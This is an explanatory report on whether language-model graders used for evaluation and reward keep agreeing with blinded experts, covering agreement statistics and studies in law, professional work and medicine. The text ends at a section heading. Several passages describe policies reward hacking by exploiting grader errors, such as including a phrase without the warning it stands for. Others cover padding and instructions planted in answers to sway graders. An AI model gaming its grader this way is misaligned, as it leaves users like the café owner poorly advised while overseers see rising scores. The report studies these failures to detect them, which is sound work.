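# Leading indicators of whether model graders keep tracking expert judgment

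## What are model graders, and what would it mean for them to stop tracking experts?

A model grader is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. AI developers use model graders to measure how good a system is and, increasingly, to train it. Research papers also call them "LLM judges", "autograders" or "verifiers". Using them is sound only if their verdicts track expert judgment, meaning the verdicts that people qualified in the task's field would give after examining the same work. A grader can track expert judgment when a developer first adopts it and later stop doing so, and the developer can't detect the change from the grader's scores alone.

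### Why language models grade other models

A short program can grade some tasks. If a model writes a function that sorts lists, a unit test runs the function on sample lists and compares the results with the correct ones. If the task is a calculation, the program compares the model's answer with the correct number. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this kind of checking requires a verifiable correct answer.

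A legal memo, care plan or slide deck has no single correct answer to check against. Two good memos on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad memo can contain all the right terms. People can judge such work, but they are slow and expensive. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported that expert graders spent over an hour on the average comparison in *GDPval*, a test made of real work tasks from 44 occupations. That is too slow for a developer who wants thousands of answers graded a day.

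Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed using strong language models in place of human assessors. In their tests GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. People voted for whichever of two chatbot answers they preferred, often on light requests such as a travel blog post, which is quite different from judging whether a memo gets the law right.

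Developers still adopted model graders, and now use their verdicts to compare models, supply the reward in training and filter machine-written training data, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argued in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that adoption had moved faster than any serious scrutiny of whether the verdicts measure what users think they measure.

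### Two ways to grade the same memo

Model graders work in two main ways. In pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. In rubric scoring, it checks a single answer against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement. Good rubrics take a lot of work to write. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria.

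In an invented example, a café owner asks whether she can leave her lease early, and a model writes memo A. The rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A |
|---|---|---|
| States that the tenant may leave after year three with six months' notice | 5 | met |
| Warns that unpaid rent cancels this right | 3 | met |
| Explains how to deliver the notice | 2 | not met |

The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so memo A gets (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8.

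Now suppose a grader compares memo A with memo B without a rubric. Memo B is half as long, gives the answer in its first line and explains how to deliver the notice, but it omits the warning about unpaid rent. The grader picks B because it is clearer. Under the rubric, B would have scored only 0.7, which is lower than A's score. A property lawyer might prefer either memo, depending on whether this tenant is behind on her rent.

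Each form has its own weakness. A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. If memo A cited a court case that does not exist, it would lose nothing under the three criteria above. An overall verdict without a list of criteria, or rubric-free grading, can in principle take account of any flaw, but it gives less insight into the reasons, and in pairwise form it can depend on irrelevant details such as the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped them, it kept to the same verdict only 65% of the time. Nor is the itemized method always closer to the experts. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a case in which a grader built on GPT-5.4 followed attorneys' orderings better through pairwise judgments than through a rubric. (Developers can also combine the two forms and give a pairwise grader the rubric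 to read.)

### How a score becomes a reward

An evaluation only records the grader's score, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to change the model. The model being trained is called the policy, and the reward is the number the training procedure uses to measure how good an output was.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. For each request, the policy writes 16 answers, and a model grader, in this case GPT-4o-mini, scores each one using a rubric written for that request. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less so, and repeats the process with the next batch of requests. Checking by program is a special case in which the rubric has one criterion, "the answer is correct", and a program marks it. When the task is to write a memo rather than do a sum, a model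 does the marking, so the policy's learning is limited by how well the training grader, the model whose scores serve as the reward, can tell good memos from bad.

Suppose the grader credits the criterion about unpaid rent whenever a memo contains the words "unpaid rent", whether or not the memo says that arrears cancel the right to leave. In an evaluation, this mistake scores some memos 0.3 too high. In training, it rewards every memo that contains the phrase, so the policy learns to include the phrase but not the warning. After enough rounds, nearly all memos contain the phrase and the average score has risen, but the café owner is no better advised. The policy learns this error because it is consistent. Errors in random directions do less harm because they largely cancel over many answers.

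The mistake in this example is realistic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that the graders used in training gave credit to answers that only mentioned the right topic when the criterion required a precise claim, and to answers that supplied one element when it required two. The choice of grader also matters, since changing the grader but not the rubric produced a meaningfully different policy in the experiments of *Judging the Judges* (2026).

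### Tracking is a relation over time

A grader tracks experts if its verdicts keep following theirs over time, as outputs improve and policies train against the grader. Its scores should rise when experts find this year's memos better than last year's and stay the same when experts see no improvement. A grader that has always been a little harsh can still track experts, provided its harshness does not vary with the quality or origin of the work.

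One good validation does not show that a grader will keep tracking experts. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert-written rubrics for law and finance, had several model graders and two experts per task mark answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The chosen grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached an average kappa of 0.60 with the experts, who reached 0.59 with each other. This strong result supports using o4-mini on those answers under those rubrics. It does not show that o4-mini would agree with experts on answers from the stronger models that followed, or from a model trained at length with o4-mini as its grader.

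Running the grader again does not show whether it still tracks experts. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences between reliability, which means that repeated measurements give the same result, and validity, which means that the result reflects what one set out to measure. A grader that has stopped tracking experts may be as reliable as before, so testing its validity requires new expert verdicts on new outputs.

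### How tracking can fail

Outputs can improve beyond what the grader can assess. Weak memos have faults that any careful reader would notice, such as a missing section or figures that do not add up. As models improve, these faults disappear, leaving those that only a specialist would catch. Zheng and colleagues found an early form of this problem in mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, in at least one case on an elementary problem that it could solve on its own. With a reference solution, it did so in 3 of 20. Current models would do far better on such problems, but current graders also face far better answers, and their reliability depends on how their ability compares with the quality of those answers.

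Every grader makes some errors, and training can also exploit these, even when the outputs are not especially good. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists, which added no information, and two of the three graders they tested preferred the padded version 91% of the time. *SoK* cites a study of more recent, rubric-based graders in which instructions planted inside an answer and aimed at the grader succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on average. Researchers devised those tricks on purpose, but a policy can learn to exploit a grader without any such intention, because training makes whatever raises the score more frequent. The result is over-optimization, in which the score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

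The remaining possibility is that grader and policy share blind spots, since language models learn from similar data and the two often come from the same company. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader from the GPT family may give high marks to clinical text from a GPT model because neither can recognize the error in it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on questions with known answers. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct 71% of the time and the unrelated Llama-3.1-70B as correct 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine graders, models that made mistakes similar to the grader's own received higher marks, even after a correction for their real accuracy. The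 study also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued since early 2025, when the data end, newer graders will not necessarily be more independent of the models they grade.

Shared blind spots are hard to detect because a second model grader will tend to agree with the first. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), the model that came closest to the experts, OLMo 2 32B, had a kappa of only 0.11 with them in one set of pairwise comparisons, compared with 0.39 with the other models. The low agreement with experts may partly be because judgments about replies to hate speech are contestable, but that would not explain why the models agreed so much more with each other.

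The remedy depends on why the grader fails. If outputs have become too difficult for the grader to judge, the natural remedy is a more capable one. If the policy has learned to exploit the grader's errors, a grader it has never trained against can expose them. If all available models make the same error, neither measure helps much, and only people or a factual check that does not rely on a model will reveal it.

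### Three signals, and what makes a signal early

Three measurements bear on whether tracking still holds:

- The agreement rate between model graders and blinded experts on the strongest current outputs is the share of cases in which the two reach the same verdict.
- The difference between two rankings of the same models, one from a preference arena (a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers) and one from an expert-graded occupational evaluation such as GDPval, indicates whether a grader that matches popular preference would also match expert judgment.
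- The survival of training gains under independent expert review indicates whether a policy that improved by its training grader's standard also improved by that of people in the field.

Blinding means that assessors do not know who or what produced each piece of work. Without it, an expert who believes that a memo came from a machine may let that belief affect the grade. The same precaution makes sense for model graders. *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, withholds the origin of each solution from its grader.

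A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome it is meant to warn of. Here, the outcome is that users rely on poor work. A café owner, for instance, might give notice while she owes rent and find that she is still bound by the lease. Complaints, corrections and lawsuits are lagging indicators because they arrive after the harm. Each of the three signals is a leading indicator only if someone measures it while the developer can still replace the grader, stop the training run or hold back the model. An expert review can serve this purpose before release, but six months later it can only help explain the complaints.

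## How should agreement between a model grader and experts be measured?

Each of the three signals comes from comparing one set of verdicts with another, and the same verdicts can yield an agreement rate of 50%, 67% or 75%, depending on the method. Agreement also tends to fall as the two works in a comparison get closer in quality, even if the grader hasn't become worse.

### Counting ties

Suppose a property lawyer and a model grader compare the same six pairs of lease memos. Each records a verdict of 1 if they judge the first memo better, 0 if they judge the second better and 0.5 for a tie. The credit for each pair is 1 − |H − A|, where H is the lawyer's verdict and A is the grader's. The credit is 1 for identical verdicts, 0 for opposite verdicts and 0.5 when only one of the two verdicts is a tie.

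| Pair | Lawyer (H) | Grader (A) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average credit is 4/6, or 67%. Patwardhan and colleagues used this measure for GDPval. A stricter count, which credits only identical verdicts, gives 3/6, or 50%. Dropping the two pairs that the lawyer called ties gives 3/4, or 75%. All three counts are defensible, but a reader who compares 75% in one paper with 50% in another will mistake a difference in counting method for a difference in agreement.

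Under the half-credit measure, a grader that tossed a coin for every pair would average 50% agreement, whatever the experts thought. One that called every pair a tie would do better, because it would earn half credit on each clear preference and full credit on each tie. If experts called a fifth of the pairs ties, that grader would score 60%. The 66% agreement between GDPval's grader and the experts, and the 71% among the experts themselves, are therefore closer than they look to what a grader could score without reading the work.

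The same formula measures agreement between two experts. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged the credits for every pair of experts who had graded the same piece of work, then averaged over all the pieces. If three lawyers score a pair of memos 1, 1 and 0.5, the credits between them are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.67. A grader that scores the same pair 1 gets credits of 1, 1 and 0.5 against the three lawyers, an average of 0.83. It agrees with the lawyers more than they agree with each other only because its score matches the majority's.

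*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on marking answers against a known correct answer. Four of them agreed with the human annotators clearly more than the annotators agreed with each other. The paper leaves open whether those four were more reliable than people or were oversimplifying the judgments.

### Correcting for chance

Two assessors can agree often just because both usually choose the same side. When a model is weak, experts prefer the human professional's memo most of the time, and so does a grader that has only learned to favor human work. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that such habits would produce:

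kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would agree if each kept their usual proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose the lawyer and the grader each prefer the human memo in 80% of pairs and agree on 85% of pairs. By chance, both would choose the human memo in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and the model's memo in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. If each had preferred the human memo in half of the pairs, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, 0.53 counts as moderate agreement and 0.70 as substantial.

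Correcting for chance matters most when models are improving. As a model approaches the quality of human work, the 80–20 split moves toward 50–50 and chance agreement falls from 68% toward 50%. At 50–50, a grader whose kappa was still 0.53 would have a raw agreement of about 77%, down from 85%. Someone who tracked only the raw rate would report a decline even though the chance-corrected agreement had not changed.

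Kappa can fail too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes an extreme case in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with the better answer marked in each. The usual software for loading the set always puts the better answer first, so a grader that picked the first answer every time would have perfect raw agreement. Kappa would be zero for every grader, good or bad, because chance agreement equals observed agreement when only one label can be correct. After the researchers shuffled the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

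Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa for GDPval because, they said, such statistics are less directly applicable to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. But some versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses, and Han and colleagues used one for annotators who scored on the same scale and got 0.79. A chance-corrected figure for GDPval would have been possible, and it would make results for weak and strong models easier to compare.

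### What 21 graders show about the choice of measure

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these measures so far, with 21 graders from nine providers, three test sets and about 541,000 judgments. On one of those sets, MT-Bench, the collection of chat answers from the early work by Zheng and colleagues, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, matched 84.9% of the human verdicts but had a kappa of only 0.51.

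The paper attributes the gap between 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on MT-Bench to chance, but chance can account for only about half of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts, which occur in roughly equal proportions, so chance agreement is about one third, and correcting 84.9% for that gives a kappa of 0.77. The remaining difference probably comes from ties, because the raw rate excludes pairs that people called ties and kappa apparently includes them. With chance at one third, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all pairs, so including ties lowers the figure from 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance then lowers it to 0.51. On the other two sets, where one answer is always better, correcting the raw rate for chance alone gives a value within five points of the reported kappa for most graders. The advice to report kappa is sound, but a paper should also state how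 it handled ties.

The choice of test set mattered even more than the choice of statistic. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the graders on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which asks which of two answers is correct. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table shows 15.) Part of this shift is noise, because the kappas of all 21 graders on MT-Bench fall within a range of 0.135, and neighbors in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. But Llama's kappa also fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

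A grader's measured agreement with humans can also differ widely between studies. Mixtral 8x22B, a model from 2024, ranked first of 54 in *Judge's Verdict* with a kappa of 0.81, slightly above the human annotators' average agreement with each other. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, it ranked last of 21 on JudgeBench with a score of 0.27. *Judge's Verdict* gave the model the correct answer, while the JudgeBench test required it to work out which answer was right. A developer who wants to know whether a grader can assess legal memos learns little from either score, and none of these test sets contains professional work of the kind in GDPval.

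The same experiments show that a grader can be repeatable without being valid. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first position. An unbiased grader scores 0, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0.5. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but also the highest position bias, 0.192, which means it favored one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, swapping the order changed 37% of its verdicts, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

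From these results the paper derives a minimum routine for validating a grader: report kappa, show each pair in both orders, repeat the run at least three times, and use at least two test sets, one about preference and one about correctness. A developer can do all of this with old data in an afternoon, which is the routine's attraction. It is also why the routine cannot detect lost tracking, since no step in it calls for new expert verdicts on current outputs. (The researchers also switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of several graders to keep the comparison even, so those graders may do better in normal use.)

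### Why agreement falls when two works are close in quality

Consider pairs in which one memo really is better. An expert picks it with probability p and the grader picks it with probability q, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree if both are right, which has probability pq, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). So

expert–grader agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

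and, putting a second expert in the grader's place,

expert–expert agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

The table applies these formulas to pairs with an obvious difference and to pairs that are hard to separate.

| | Obvious difference | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Expert picks the better memo (p) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Grader picks the better memo (q) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Expert–expert agreement | 82% | 58% |
| Expert–grader agreement | 78% | 56% |
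| Gap | 4 points | 2 points |
| Relative skill | 0.875 | 0.75 |

Expert–grader agreement falls by 22 points, but most of the fall has nothing to do with the grader, because agreement between experts falls by 24. The gap between the two rates narrows, although the grader has not moved closer to the experts and remains five points less accurate than they are. The gap equals (2p − 1)(p − q), where p is the experts' accuracy and q is the grader's, so it shrinks toward zero as the experts approach guessing.

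A better guide is how much each assessor outperforms a coin toss. This margin is proportional to 2p − 1 for the expert and 2q − 1 for the grader, and the ratio (2q − 1)/(2p − 1) is the grader's relative skill. A ratio of 1 means the grader is as good as an expert, and 0 means it is guessing. The ratio is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 on the obvious pairs and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 on the close pairs, so the grader's relative skill is lower on the close pairs even though the gap between the agreement rates is half as large.

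Nobody can observe p and q directly, but the ratio does not require them. The agreement formula can be rewritten as ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1), and it follows that

relative skill = (expert–grader agreement − 0.5) / (expert–expert agreement − 0.5).

For the close pairs, this ratio is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75 again. GDPval's 66% and 71% give roughly the same value if we ignore ties.

When agreement is near 50%, small measurement errors change the ratio a lot. If a study measured expert–expert agreement on the close pairs as 60% instead of 58%, the grader's relative skill would come out as 0.6 rather than 0.75. The decline in skill also has only a small effect on the agreement rate. A grader that had kept its relative skill of 0.875 on the close pairs would agree with experts 57% of the time instead of 56%, and detecting a one-point difference takes a great many comparisons.

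#### What the derivation assumes

The formulas assume that one memo in each pair is truly better, that nobody calls a tie, that all experts are equally accurate, that all pairs in a group are equally hard, and that errors are independent. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real data.

Combining obvious and close pairs hides the grader's weaker performance on the close ones. If half the pairs are obvious and half are close, overall agreement is 67% between expert and grader and 70% between experts, so relative skill is 0.85. This is near the value for the obvious pairs because they have more weight in the ratio. To measure the grader's performance on the strongest outputs, a developer has to compute relative skill for those outputs alone.

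Shared biases distort the measurement more. Suppose confident wording sways both the lawyer and the grader, so that in every hundred close pairs they are both right in five more and both wrong in five more. Agreement between them rises from 56% to 66%, although neither has become better at finding the stronger memo. If the experts don't share the bias with each other to the same extent, relative skill comes out as 0.16/0.08, and the grader seems twice as skilled as an expert.

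The error can also understate a grader's skill, because lawyers who trained in the same tradition may share a habit that the grader lacks. If that habit raises expert–expert agreement from 58% to 68%, relative skill appears to be 0.33 when the true value is 0.75. If the grader shares the habit and both rates rise by 10 points, the effect does not cancel out, and the ratio becomes 0.16/0.18, or 0.89. Length used to be the standard example of a bias that graders shared with people, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in any of their 21 graders. They used a single prompt on chat answers, so the result may not carry over to long professional documents.

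Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish skill from shared bias. Telling them apart requires some pairs in which the better work is known in advance, for example because someone has planted a fault in a copy of a sound memo. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the RAND Corporation that automates this kind of test. It rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric and checks that the grader's verdict changes, or alters only the layout or wording and checks that the verdict stays the same.

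Testing a grader on records with known faults also shows whether it tends to miss violations or reject good work. In one test, the RAND researchers took records of AI agents at work and edited 16 to satisfy a rubric and 16 to violate it. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of the good records and 11 of the bad ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 12 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones, so both scored 26 out of 32. Sixteen records of each kind are far too few to rank the two models, but the example shows that graders with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of errors. A grader that misses violations is more dangerous as a source of reward, because a policy can learn to commit the violations it misses.

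Researchers often compare a grader with the majority verdict of several experts, which is more accurate than any one of them. Setting that agreement rate beside the rate at which two individual experts agree can also make a grader look as good as an expert when it is worse. If each expert is right with probability p = 0.7, the majority of three independent experts is right 78% of the time. A grader that is right with probability q = 0.65 agrees with that majority in 58.5% of pairs, while two individual experts agree in 58%. Patwardhan and colleagues and Han and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing both the grader and the experts with individual experts.

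### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

So far, agreement has meant that the grader and the experts give the same verdict on the same piece of work. Many evaluations only need the grader to rank models in the same order as the experts would. Either kind of agreement can be high while the other is low.

Suppose experts compare the work of models X and Y with that of human professionals on 100 tasks each. X beats the professionals on 50 tasks and Y beats them on 46. A model grader agrees with the experts on 194 of the 200 comparisons, and in the other six it turns a loss for Y into a win. Item-level agreement is 97%, but the grader ranks Y above X, with 52 wins to 50. Six errors reverse the ranking because they all favor Y, as they might if the same company made Y and the grader.

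A grader that reproduces the expert's verdict on one task in five and tosses a coin on the rest agrees with experts 60% of the time. If experts give three models win rates of 70%, 50% and 30%, this grader will give them 54%, 50% and 46% on average. With enough tasks, it will rank the models in the same order as the experts, even though its verdict on any particular memo is weak evidence of what an expert would decide.

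The second grader could be good enough for a developer choosing between two models, but it would be a poor source of reward because training depends on verdicts about single answers. Those answers come from the same policy and respond to the same request, so they are likely to be similar in quality. Training therefore relies on the comparisons in which agreement is lowest and a decline is hardest to see, and a grader that ranks different models well may still make those comparisons badly.

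Correlation measures whether the grader's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores, regardless of their level. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical grader that scores every answer 0.3 lower than people do. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95 but its kappa is only 0.45, and they conclude that correlation alone is not enough. They are right when the score decides whether an answer passes. For tracking over time, a constant offset is mostly harmless, because it changes neither the order of models nor which answers score above the average in training.

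The essay-scoring results of Dev and colleagues show how much correlation and exact agreement can differ. On a scale from 1 to 6, four graders had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the reference scores. But when the researchers paraphrased ten essays without changing their content, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of them. Its average error in the essay tests was about a third of a point, so most of the misses must have been small.

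### How a validation can go wrong

A correct agreement formula doesn't help if the experts' verdicts are not independent of the grader's. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade answers to questions about images from Korean online forums. To check the grader, four people read its verdicts on 250 answers and rated how appropriate each one was on a five-point scale. The paper reports a correlation of 0.82, which it describes as high agreement with human judgment.

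Those people were reviewing an existing verdict, which is easier than marking an answer from scratch and encourages them to go along with it. Suppose a reviewer accepts the grader's verdict without scrutinizing it four times out of five and judges afresh the rest of the time. If both are right 70% of the time, the reviewer's fresh verdicts would agree with the grader's in 58% of cases, but the reviewer would approve 92% of the grader's verdicts overall. This kind of review therefore cannot supply an agreement rate, though it can still catch gross mistakes. Choi and colleagues found that the disputed verdicts mostly came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency. The paper also reports strong agreement among four model graders, but they could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

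Blinding can fail even when researchers are careful. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files that experts compared, but they note that style may still have revealed the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers left the style alone because changing it would have changed the work itself, and style is part of the quality of a slide deck or a client letter. An expert who recognizes the source may then let the company's reputation affect the grade. Agreement rises if the model grader shares that bias and falls if it has the opposite one. Asking the experts afterward to guess who produced each piece would show how well the blinding had worked.

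Agreement rates can also leave out the work that the grader handles worst. The GDPval figures cover only cases in which the grader returned a valid score, and they exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because it often could not grade them or was unlikely to do so reliably. Some tasks needed internet access or software in languages other than Python, and the grader struggled with sounds other than speech. Excluding these tasks is reasonable when measuring how well the grader performs where it works, but agreement across the whole range of tasks would probably be lower.

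Validating a grader on the items used to tune it can greatly overstate its agreement with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a system that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The grader was tuned on 15 directories of code that senior engineers had scored. It matched the engineers' scores exactly on 80% of those 15 directories, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15 and their results did not change, the rate on the 39 new directories was about 41%.

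Part of that drop may come from a change in how the directories were scored. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54, and a second model scored the other 39. Wahi had adjusted that model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The grader was therefore tested on unfamiliar code and against a different standard at the same time, and separating the two effects would require engineers' scores for the other 39 directories.

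## How closely do model graders agree with blinded experts, and does agreement fall as outputs improve?

When a precise criterion or a reference answer settles most of the question, model graders agree with qualified people about as often as those people agree with each other. They do worse when judging a whole piece of professional work. In GDPval, the grader agreed with experts less often on the work of stronger models, but the experts also agreed with each other less often, so the drop alone doesn't show that the grader had become worse.

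### GDPval's grader against people from the occupation

The 1,320 tasks in GDPval come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals based the tasks on their own past work, and each would take an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and tested its grader on this open subset.

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited assessors from each occupation. Each assessor saw the request, its reference files and at least two unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Seven models attempted every task three times, and three people compared each attempt with a human professional's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took about one person's working year.

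OpenAI also trained a grader, using GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, to compare deliverables the way these experts do. Over three runs it agreed with them 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If we ignore ties, that is a relative skill of about 0.75, and the rates correspond to an expert who picks the better deliverable in 82% of pairs and a grader that does so in 74%. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for expert comparison, which it still recommends.

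In the paper's appendix, both agreement rates were highest for the less capable models, and the grader agreed with experts less often on the outputs of capable OpenAI models.

### How much of the fall is the grader's fault?

Patwardhan and colleagues attribute the general fall in agreement to model outputs becoming closer in quality to professionals' work. Experts can easily tell a weak model's deliverable from a professional's and rarely prefer it, so they agree with each other. If a stronger model brought agreement between experts down to 60%, a grader whose relative skill stayed at 0.75 would agree with experts 57.5% of the time.

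Similarity in quality between the models' work and the professionals' does not explain why the grader did worse on OpenAI's models. On other companies' models, the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other. One of those models was Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest in the study, whose deliverables experts rated as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. If near-parity with human work were the grader's main problem, it should have agreed with experts least on Claude's deliverables.

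The paper links the result to self-preference, the tendency of models to favor their own responses. That is plausible, since the grader and the models it handled worst share a developer. Another possible cause is that the grader didn't look closely enough at the files. Experts rejected GPT-5's work mainly for formatting errors, but rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok most often for not following instructions. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. GPT-5 visually inspected its deliverables in only 15% of cases before the researchers told it to check its layouts.

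A grader built on the same model might also read a file's text without examining how the page looks. It would then overrate GPT-5's deliverables even without preferring GPT-5's writing. Missing fonts also made some human deliverables look different to the grader than they would on a professional's computer. Grading the same files with another company's model would help separate this explanation from self-preference. If that model overrated GPT-5's work to the same extent, self-preference would be an unlikely cause.

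### Medicine: single criteria and whole answers

HealthBench gives its grader a narrower task, which is to read a medical conversation and decide whether the model's answer meets a single criterion. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Both GPT-4.1 and the models whose answers it graded are now old.

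In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on newer answers, using 79 HealthBench conversations they had adapted to the Japanese health system. Two physicians per case independently judged whether an answer from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 met each criterion, and a further review settled their disagreements, producing 997 reference verdicts. The best of nine grader configurations was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It scored 0.851 on balanced F1 against these verdicts. Balanced F1 is close to the agreement rate when answers meet about half of the criteria, as they did here.

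The two physicians' agreement with each other was only 0.756, and the paper notes that all nine configurations scored higher. That comparison favors the graders, because they were scored against a reviewed standard, which is more reliable than one physician's opinion. Comparing each physician with that standard gives 0.858 and 0.898, but this favors the physicians, because their own verdicts helped determine the standard. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, where the standard presumably adopted their shared verdict, and on the rest it matched one of them. Their average agreement with the standard would therefore be 75.6 + 24.4/2 = 87.8%, whichever of them was right, and the mean of the two reported scores is 0.878.

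A fairer figure is the grader's agreement with an individual physician, which can be estimated. On the 24.4% of criteria where the physicians disagreed, the grader always matched one of them, so its agreement with an individual physician averages 50%. If the grader matched the standard equally often on disputed and undisputed criteria, its overall agreement with an individual physician was about 76.5% (0.851 × 75.6 + 0.5 × 24.4). If it matched the standard less often on disputed criteria, the figure is higher. So on answers from 2026 models, this grader probably agreed with a physician at least as often as another physician did (75.6%).

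Hisada and colleagues also report a less favorable result, on 52 conversations for which the original HealthBench physicians' verdicts are public. Graders working in English scored about 0.67 against those physicians, who scored 0.73 against each other. Treated as agreement rates, these scores give a relative skill of about 0.75, the same as in GDPval. The quality of the criteria may partly explain why this result is less favorable. Physicians had just reviewed the Japanese criteria, and more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original rubrics. Some criteria broke off mid-sentence, and others contradicted each other. Graders and physicians are likely to read such criteria differently.

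A grader and an expert can also agree on whether an answer meets a criterion when the criterion itself is wrong. In one case about chest pain, the machine-translated rubric required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met that criterion, while 48 met the localized version, which asks for Japan's 119. A physician and a grader could agree that an answer lacked the Brazilian numbers, and the score would still penalize good advice. In conversations that needed no changes, rewording a criterion for Japan flipped 17.7% of verdicts, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked unchanged criteria again. The ranking of the 18 models stayed largely the same, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed the problem.

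Graders agree with specialists much less when judging whole medical answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists compared shuffled answers without knowing which system wrote them, and frontier models then made the same comparisons under the same conditions. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best but ordered the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists' results was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, and −0.067, essentially zero, for an ensemble of models. Some of this disagreement would be noise if the lower-ranked systems were close in quality.

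The graders' judgments also showed bigger differences between the systems than the specialists' did. Random errors would have shrunk those differences by pulling every win rate toward 50%. Bigger differences and a different ranking suggest that the graders had consistent preferences that the specialists did not share, which a policy can learn to exploit.

### Proofs and research work

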